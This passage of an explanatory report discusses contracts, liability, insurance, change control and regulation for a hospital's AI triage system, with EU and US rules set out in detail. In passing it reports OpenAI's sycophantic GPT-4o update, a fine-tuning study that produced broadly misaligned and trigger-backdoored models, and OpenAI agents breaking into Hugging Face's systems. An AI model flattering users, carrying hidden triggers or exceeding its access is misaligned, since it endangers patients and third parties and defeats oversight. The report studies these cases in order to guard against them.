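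Each member state has to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that Germany's parliament had scheduled its bill for 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, confirms that the bill passed that week. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. In a country that misses the deadline, patients generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts should interpret existing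 law in line with it as far as they can.

National laws will also differ on latent defects. Manufacturers normally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it. If a model had a dangerous tendency that no known test could reveal, an injured patient might therefore win compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

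### Faults that arrive with an update

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The directive removes this defence for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of updates needed for safety, while the product is within the manufacturer's control. Januschewsky also lists faulty updates and missing security updates among the possible grounds for liability.

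Suppose the supplier switches the hospital group's system to a new version of the model in August, and the system then misses a patient's stroke symptoms. The supplier could not defend itself by pointing out that the version tested in April would have recognised them. The model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the group substantially modifies the system outside the supplier's control, it can become liable as a manufacturer.

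The directive gives the hospital group no claim for its own financial losses, such as the cost of rechecking old answers. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive on fault-based claims, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were still divided over reviving such rules in October 2026. For now, the group has to secure compensation for such losses in the contract.

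### Insurance for AI faults

A supplier's liability helps the hospital group and its patients only if the supplier can pay, and ordinary business insurance may not cover the loss. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adds the broadest of these to a general liability policy does not pay for injuries arising from generative AI.

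*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at German insurance brokers, warns that existing business policies may not cover the liabilities created by the new EU rules. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their policies treat software, lost data and psychological injury, and whether those policies cover promises to indemnify customers.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses caused by AI tools performing worse than expected. To decide whether performance has fallen, an insurer needs an earlier measurement. The hospital group's acceptance results could provide one, but if the system was already just as dangerous in April, the policy might not pay because performance hasn't fallen.

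The group should read the supplier's policy itself, including the exclusions, and find out whether other customers share the limit. If 1,000 customers use the same system, one fault could harm patients at all of them at once. A policy that pays at most $10 million a year in total would then pay an average of $10,000 per customer.

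## Changes to the AI system after handover

The supplier's guarantees and insurance apply to the system the hospital group accepted on 7 May, but by August the group may be using a different system.

A single handover date suits a power station because the plant is largely the same a year after it passes its tests. Parts wear out and the control software may need updates, but the owner decides when to replace a turbine, and its engineers can watch the work. The hospital group, however, shares control of its AI system with the model developer and the supplier. The developer can withdraw or replace the model. The supplier can rewrite the instructions, loosen a filter or switch to a cheaper model. The group itself can revise a leaflet, connect the system to its prescription records or open it to children's clinics.

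Developers often sell dated versions of a model so that customers can keep using the same one for a while, but the developer decides when to retire it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives the example of a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers it would retire this version on 30 November, 61 days later. The version's name includes the date 29 September 2025, so it lasted about 14 months, compared with the 20 years that the foundations at Robin Rigg were supposed to last.

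### How much behaviour can change

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its usual evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and released the update anyway. A system that behaves this way could harm a patient by congratulating her when she writes that she has stopped taking her tablets.

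Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for another purpose. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread work across its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A contract that only required the model version to stay the same would not have prevented the decline.

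Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on further examples, can affect answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The training did not have this effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a security class. The researchers also made a version that misbehaved almost only when the message contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the change. If a hospital's supplier trained the system on drafts that staff had approved, some of those drafts would contain errors, though the supplier would not have chosen bad examples deliberately.

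Many updates change the system much less. For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted the new model's rates about as well overall as Williams and colleagues' simulation did. This supports a shorter test for small changes, provided the test can also detect the occasional large one.

### The US government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has a contract clause that deals with changing models. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulation that it can use before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials could use the clause before the effective date and may add it to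 existing contracts.

GSA issued its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It covered all purchases of AI capabilities, prohibited foreign AI systems, and made the contractor responsible for compliance by any other company whose AI it used. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the pushback from industry as substantial. GSA then published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August.

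The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors integrate or use a model that another company owns, and cannot force that company to change its standard terms or disclose its secrets. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when the owner refuses. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed several revisions but considered it unworkable to pass duties down to developers who publish a model's weights. It also asked for a phased start. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections.

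The final clause adopts some of the changes that industry requested:

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All purchases of AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where the model is incidental | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
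| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles", with a ban on encoding partisan judgements | The same principles and a similar ban | Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective |
| Suspending use | Until the contractor deals with performance problems | Until the contractor deals with performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

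GSA's final clause excludes tools that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run a model handling government data. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

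### Time to evaluate a successor

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. Zava reports that the final clause sets a minimum of 30 calendar days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, the same periods as in the March draft. Because the clause requires only reasonable efforts, a contractor that tries properly and fails may have complied even though the agency had no time to test the successor.

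The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", and developers can number their versions as they like. It also set no pass mark and gave the agency no right to keep the old model if the successor did badly, although the agency could suspend use. The hospital group would need to add a pass mark and a right to refuse the successor, or its evaluation might have no effect.

Thirty days is enough for a full test if the group has enough doctors, because the group can replay recorded messages instead of waiting for new ones. Confirming the limit on severe errors takes about 1,000 hours of marking. With about 22 working days in the window, the group would need six doctors working full time. A 15-day window would require 11 or 12.

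With access to both versions at once, the group can also run a comparison that requires less marking. It can send the same 10,000 messages to each version and have doctors mark only the answers that differ in substance. Suppose the new version makes nine moderate errors that the old one avoided, and avoids four that the old one made. The new version looks worse, but if the two were equally good, it would still make nine or more of those 13 errors about 13% of the time. The group would need more messages before drawing a conclusion. This comparison also can't show how many errors the two versions share, so it can't replace the full test.

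### Notice of harmful changes

A contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the model significantly more biased, weakens its safeguards or makes it less accurate. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the negative effects it found.

The June draft had defined a material change as "any modification that could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, objected that any software change could have such an effect. People may update a system's components many times a day, and automated tools may adjust them several times an hour, so the association considered it technically infeasible to collect and report all these changes. This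 is a good objection to a duty to report every change. A buyer that received thousands of notices would also probably stop reading them.

The duty to report only harmful changes is also weak, because the seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, and a contractor that rarely tests its system will have little to report. Even a prompt notice can arrive late, because the hospital group's system answers about 11,700 messages in seven days. If a change raised the rate of severe errors to one in 1,000, patients would receive about 12 answers with severe errors in that time. A hospital contract should require notice before any planned change and prompt notice of any harm discovered later.

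### The right to run benchmarks

Rather than rely on these notices, the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The March draft required contractors to provide the tools and interfaces for this, but according to Zava, they need only make best efforts to do so under the final clause.

The hospital group would need the same right, extended to tests that its doctors mark.

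The June draft let the government keep its test data and methods secret unless it used them to terminate a contract. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that contractors could not tell whether they were complying and would raise their prices to cover the risk. It accepted that publishing the exact tests would let companies build models to pass them, so it asked for a fixed, high-level description when the parties sign the contract. This is a reasonable compromise, and the hospital group follows the same principle by keeping its messages secret and publishing its criteria.

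### When another company controls the model

The hospital group's evaluation window is least secure when another company decides to retire the model, which is when the group needs it most. The final clause then requires the contractor only to notify the group within five business days of receiving that company's notice, and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. This exception, which was not in the March draft, probably reflects what an integrator can deliver, but it leaves the group with a much weaker promise.

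If a contractor had received Anthropic's notice on 30 September 2026, it could have waited until 7 October to tell the buyer, leaving 54 days before the model's retirement. The hospital group's original timetable allows 75 days from the start of the first performance test to the end of the second repeat. If the successor failed the first test and the first repeat, the old model would be retired before the second repeat ended.

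Testing tools may disappear too. Zava notes that OpenAI had also scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November. A hospital that keeps its test messages and marking records on its own computers would at least avoid rebuilding them in the middle of an evaluation.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a significant change, which could discourage improvements. Since the law changed in December 2022, the FDA has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

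The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for the following:

- A description of the planned changes, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol that covers the data, any retraining, the performance tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

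If a changed device fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so the manufacturer can't rely on them to make up for an existing fault.

An early FDA discussion paper gave the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer would need a new review to claim that the software predicts instability, because doctors would then be using it for a different purpose.

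The hospital group and its supplier could put a similar plan in their contract. It would work well for changes to leaflets and filters, since the supplier knows what it intends to change. It would work less well for a new model, because neither the supplier nor the group can describe in advance what the developer will alter. They can still agree on the tests and pass marks, but tests written for the old model may not cover the new one's faults, so the plan should require more testing when the supplier knows less about a change.

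### A re-acceptance rule for the hospital group

The contract can begin by recording exactly what the group accepted in May: the model version, the supplier's instructions, the filters, the leaflets, the connected tools and any stored examples. The parties then apply this rule to every change:

| Change | Test before it reaches patients | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| New screen colours or a corrected telephone number | None | The supplier, which records the change |
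| A revised leaflet, reworded instructions, a changed filter or a minor version of the same model | Partial test | The group's safety lead, a doctor responsible for the system |
| A major version, a different model, fine-tuning, a new tool, a new permitted use or a new group of patients | Full test, then release to 5% of messages | The group, through a new safety sign-off |
| A change that the supplier cannot describe | Full test | The group, through a new safety sign-off |

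In the partial test, doctors mark about 4,740 answers to replayed messages. This is enough to confirm the limit on moderate errors if they find no more than one. The system must also handle 299 recorded urgent messages without a miss, resist the earlier attacks and stay within the limit on refusals. If the change concerns one medicine, the testers add extra messages about it. Two doctors would each need about 79 hours to mark the answers, which fits into a 15-day window.

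This test is too small to confirm that a version meets the limit on severe errors, so a single severe error should trigger the full test. A version that made severe errors at five times the permitted rate would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one in the sample.

The group should compare every new version with the one it accepted in May, because small losses add up. If ten successive updates each raised the error rate by 10%, the final rate would be 2.6 times the original, although no single update would look alarming. A full test once a year, even without a major change, would give further protection.

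Nobody can apply the rule to a change they don't know about, such as Anthropic's routing error. To detect such changes, the group could send the same 200 invented messages through the system every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If half of all misrouted requests produce a visible fault, the first night's check would almost certainly find the problem when 16% of requests are misrouted, and would have about a 55% chance of finding it at 0.8%. Each further night improves the odds. The supplier should not know which messages are part of the check.

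These tests determine only whether the group accepts a change under its contract. A large enough change may also count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act.

### Rolling back

In April 2025, OpenAI first reduced the flattery by changing its instructions to the model, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. The hospital group's system answers more than 1,600 messages a day, so the first response to a problem has to be faster. Any nurse in charge of a shift should be able to put all answers back under staff approval without proving a fault or asking the supplier.

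The group's safety lead could then order a rollback to the last accepted version. The supplier should also be able to roll back on its own initiative, provided it tells the group at once. Neither side should be able to reinstall the newer version until it has passed the required test. The old version also has to match the current leaflets and tools, since an answer that was correct in May could be out of date by August. The two sides should practise a rollback during trial operation.

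A rollback is possible only while the old model exists. If the developer retires it before a successor has passed the tests, the successor should only draft answers, and staff should approve each one, as in the original trial. At $30 an hour, this would cost about $25,000 a month. The supplier should pay because it chose the model, which would also give it a good reason to begin the tests early. If the group cannot find enough staff, it should limit the system to the messages its staff have time to check.

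The group could avoid some of this disruption by testing a second developer's model in advance and keeping it ready, though this would require another full test. The supplier could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The developer could not retire that copy, but the supplier would have to fix any faults in it.

### Updates that fix a danger

A re-acceptance rule can also keep a dangerous system in use until a safer one passes its tests. Newer models may be much better. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) scores answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. GPT-4o scored 32%, and the later model o3 scored 60%. A hospital that refused every upgrade to avoid risk could give its patients worse advice.

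Suppose the hospital group's system gives 20 dangerous answers a month about one medicine, and the supplier offers a fix. Testing the fix for 15 days would allow about ten more dangerous answers. But if the untested fix had a 5% chance of introducing a fault that caused 200 dangerous answers before anyone noticed, installing it immediately would also cause ten on average (0.05 × 200). Whether to wait depends on how likely the fix is to go wrong, which is hard to know without testing it.

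Safety updates sometimes cause failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update to help its software detect new attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. The company had sent the update to all those customers at once, and afterwards introduced staged releases for updates of this kind.

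The hospital group can usually avoid choosing between a known fault and an untested fix by having staff approve every answer about the medicine while the doctors test the fix. The contract could also let the supplier immediately install an emergency change that only blocks an answer, disconnects a tool or passes more messages to staff. The partial test would follow within 15 days. These changes still need monitoring, because a filter that sends the nurses an extra 5,000 messages a month could delay their response to urgent ones.

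This solution depends on having staff who can take over. A company whose AI system answers millions of customers may not have them, and some faults are too dangerous to leave in place for two weeks. The company may have to shut down the affected part of the service, or release the fix to a small share of users and watch for new faults before releasing it to more.

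## Buyer acceptance and government permission to release

The hospital group can accept a system that exceeds the contract's limit on severe errors, perhaps in return for a lower price, because a buyer may waive its rights under its contract with the supplier. The patients aren't parties to the contract, so they can't insist on the limit.

A buyer may even save money by putting patients at risk. Suppose that each month staff approval costs the group $25,000 and prevents five severe errors, each of which would do $200,000 of harm. If injured patients trace the cause and win compensation in only one case in 50, the errors would cost the group an average of $20,000 a month. The group would save $5,000 a month by ending staff approval, and patients would bear the other $980,000 of harm. Most hospitals would not reason like this, and doctors have professional duties that no contract can remove,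 but the contract itself does not prevent it.

Other people at risk have no connection with the hospital. If the model behind the system can also help criminals break into computer networks, the victims might be customers of a bank that has never used the model. The hospital group has no reason to test for this.

### Permits beside contract certificates

The law requires a public official's approval of a new building in addition to the buyer's acceptance. Under the International Building Code, a model code that most of the United States uses in some form, nobody may occupy a new building until an official has inspected it and issued a certificate of occupancy, so a buyer who has already taken it over can't let tenants in without that certificate.

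| | Taking-Over Certificate | Certificate of occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The buyer or its engineer | A public official |
| What the works must meet | The contract | Building and safety law |
| Whom it mainly protects | The buyer | Occupants, visitors and neighbours |
| Whether the buyer can waive a defect | Yes | No |
| What happens without it | The contractor keeps the risk and may owe damages for delay | Nobody may use the building |

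UNCITRAL likewise treats tests that local law requires as additional to the tests in the contract. A plant can pass one set and fail the other. Safety inspectors don't care whether a power station produces 392 MW or the promised 400, but they can stop it from running with a faulty relief valve, even if the buyer has agreed to overlook the fault.

Occupancy certificates have other features that would suit AI. An official can let part of a building open early if that part is safe, and can revoke a certificate that was based on false information. An owner who turns a warehouse into a nightclub needs a new certificate, because the old one covered a different use.

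### High-risk AI systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to this arrangement for AI systems, although in many cases no outsider checks the system before its release. Its strictest rules cover two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI that serves as a regulated product, such as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, such as a part of a lift, if product law already requires an outside check. The second is AI for specific listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) explains that a tool that assesses creditworthiness may be high-risk, but a fraud detector isn't high-risk merely because a bank uses it. A supplier can also argue that its system performs only a narrow task and poses no significant risk,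 as long as it records its reasons.

If the hospital group were in the EU, its system might belong to both groups. The list includes emergency patient triage, and the system decides which messages a nurse should see at once. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is also usually a medical device.

The Act makes the "provider" responsible, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which here would be the supplier. Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It also needs a quality management system and a technical file. The file describes the system's purpose, design, data, known risks and human oversight. It also includes the test results, the metrics used and a plan for monitoring the system in use. The provider must keep the file for ten years.

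Who checks the file depends on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards; otherwise an outside body |
| The other seven listed areas | The provider |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever must assess that product under its own law, which for most medical software includes an outside body |

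The outside body is called a notified body because a national authority has designated it to assess products. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's breast implants. After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark to show buyers and officials that the product meets EU requirements. Providers must also register most systems for listed uses in an EU database.

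A triage system that was not a medical device could therefore carry the CE mark even if no one outside the supplier had tested it. Lawmakers chose self-assessment partly because few certifiers had experience with such systems. National authorities can still demand the file, order a system off the market and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But they would usually act after the system had reached the public. The mark also doesn't confirm any particular error rate, since the Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy. A hospital that wants no more than one severe error in 10,000 answers still has to write that into its contract.

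A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. If the supplier listed leaflet updates in its file and tested how the system handles them, a new leaflet would not require another assessment. The FDA similarly lets manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance. Letting the system recommend doses would require a new assessment, because that is a new purpose. Switching to a new model may or may not be a substantial modification, so the group might need its full re-acceptance test even when the law does not require a new assessment.

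According to Okoro and Radeljić, a buyer may take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose. The hospital group should therefore check its legal position before it fine-tunes or rebrands the system. A supplier can't avoid the Act just by running its system abroad. Okoro and Radeljić give the example of a credit score produced in Lagos that a European lender relies on.

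The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The start dates moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The hospital group's system, which starts in March 2027, would not be subject to the high-risk rules at first. Medical device law would apply from the first day if the system counts as a device.

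### General-purpose models in the European Union

The developer of a general-purpose model needs no conformity assessment, notified body or CE mark for the model. It must provide documentation to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any risks to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

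These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the developer, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It does not decide in advance whether a developer may release a model.

The difference arises because an assessor can judge a triage system against its stated purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses, more than any file could cover. As a result, the EU requires a formal assessment before release for a high-risk system that sorts job applications, but not for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

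### Government testing before release

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test powerful models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, concentrates on national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute tests for similar dangers and also examines how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards and whether a model might escape human control. Both have relied on agreements with developers.

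A developer can end a testing agreement whenever it wants. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the British institute would not receive the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute has no legal right to test a model, so it can hardly block a release.

In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). It orders national security agencies to create a secret benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days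 before they release it to other trusted partners. The order calls this framework voluntary and rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to require permits lawfully.

Events soon showed that the government could hold back a model by other means:

- **12 June:** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports that it ended public access to both models. The government later lifted the restrictions.
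- **26 June:** OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.
- **8 July:** The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.
- **9 July:** OpenAI released the model to the public, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*.

The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that one administration controls releases in secret and could use that power to help a favoured company or punish a critic. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*).

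The secrecy also makes the process almost useless to a buyer. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its framework in August without publishing it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the test secret but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. An enterprise customer could then also find out whether the review applies to a developer.

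The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres take no money from the developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would make errors easier to catch but add some delay.

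In September, six companies signed a separate accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the commitment as nonbinding, so a developer that missed these dates would not be breaking the law.

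### Proposals in the US Congress

Congress had passed no law on releasing frontier models by early December 2026, but members had put forward three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Hashim (2026) criticises in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

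| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Safety standards | How the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standards | It can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for approval | It can refuse approval, which every advanced model needs before release |
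| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set by the government | The Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce may not set any | It has to persuade a federal court |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan is responsible for the revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Supporters say flexible evaluation can keep up with AI better than detailed rules can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom praised the original bill for relying on competing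 verifiers who are accountable for real-world results.

However, an evaluator without a binding standard can count a system's errors but cannot say how many are too many. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate in September that the government, not AI companies, must set enforceable standards and that independent audits must be compulsory. The bill's effect on state law was also disputed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the bill's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. Policy Gradients explains that the July bill narrowed the override to new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force.

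Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles a certificate of occupancy, because an advanced model would need approval before anyone outside the developer could use it. Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also supply the statute that the executive order lacks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to this kind of vetting because a government that can block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may say. RANE warns that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger of political pressure but would not remove the delay to releases.

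Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*) and then a discussion draft. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, even those who have no contract with them. CAISI could limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

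Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Maloy is its only Republican backer. The government would also need enough skilled evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, in response to an earlier plan for a release gate, that such a gate is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It adds that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

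Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a model, and to make its own detailed case for why the model poses a risk. The court would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

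The best argument for a court is that it can stop an administration from using safety as a pretext, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after the events of June. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But self-certified evaluators would have an incentive to compete by offering the easiest audits. The draft would also override some state laws and permanently bar the Commerce Department from writing stronger rules. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

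The four proposals would lead to different results when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often will be for rare and severe failures. In a turnkey contract, the contractor has to show that the plant works. The MONITOR Act follows the same principle by keeping unapproved models off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, the same model would go on sale because the government could not prove the danger. Judges can review an official's decision without shifting the burden of proof to the government. A bill could let the government suspend a model for a short, fixed period on published grounds, then require a quick court hearing.

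### Can one approval replace the other?

A thousand hospitals may use the same model. If doctors at each one spent 1,000 hours checking it for severe errors, the total would be a million hours, which seems wasteful. Aviation avoids some of this repetition. A regulator certifies an aircraft design once, and each aircraft built to it then needs only a check that it matches the design and is in safe condition. Copies of a model are even more alike than aircraft of the same design, so one central test could establish a good deal about all of them, such as whether the unmodified model contains the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent.

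But the hospitals' systems have different instructions, leaflets, filters and staff, so a model that passed every government test could still be used with a filter that fails to forward urgent messages. And the benchmark under the executive order measures cyberattack capabilities, so a model could get the best possible result on it and still give dangerous advice about blood-pressure tablets.

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, recommend two rounds of tests for models that US defence and intelligence agencies buy. Evaluators first test a model in a controlled environment, then repeat the tests under realistic conditions, beginning with low-stakes work and unclassified information. If worrying behaviour appears in the second round, the model goes back to the first. The agency sets its expectations before either round, much as the hospital group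 writes its readiness criteria. Pistillo and Stix add that, to their knowledge, no evaluation can guarantee that a model is reliable. Evaluations can only reveal signs that it isn't, which is a good reason not to rely on a single early test.

Acceptance by many buyers cannot replace a government test either. If 1,000 hospitals each marked 29,956 answers from the same system and found no severe errors, they would together have about 30 million clean trials, enough to rule out severe error rates above one in 10 million. That is far better evidence than any hospital could gather alone, so hospitals should share their results. But the answers would all be replies to patients, so they would show almost nothing about what the model does for a criminal who wants to break into a bank.

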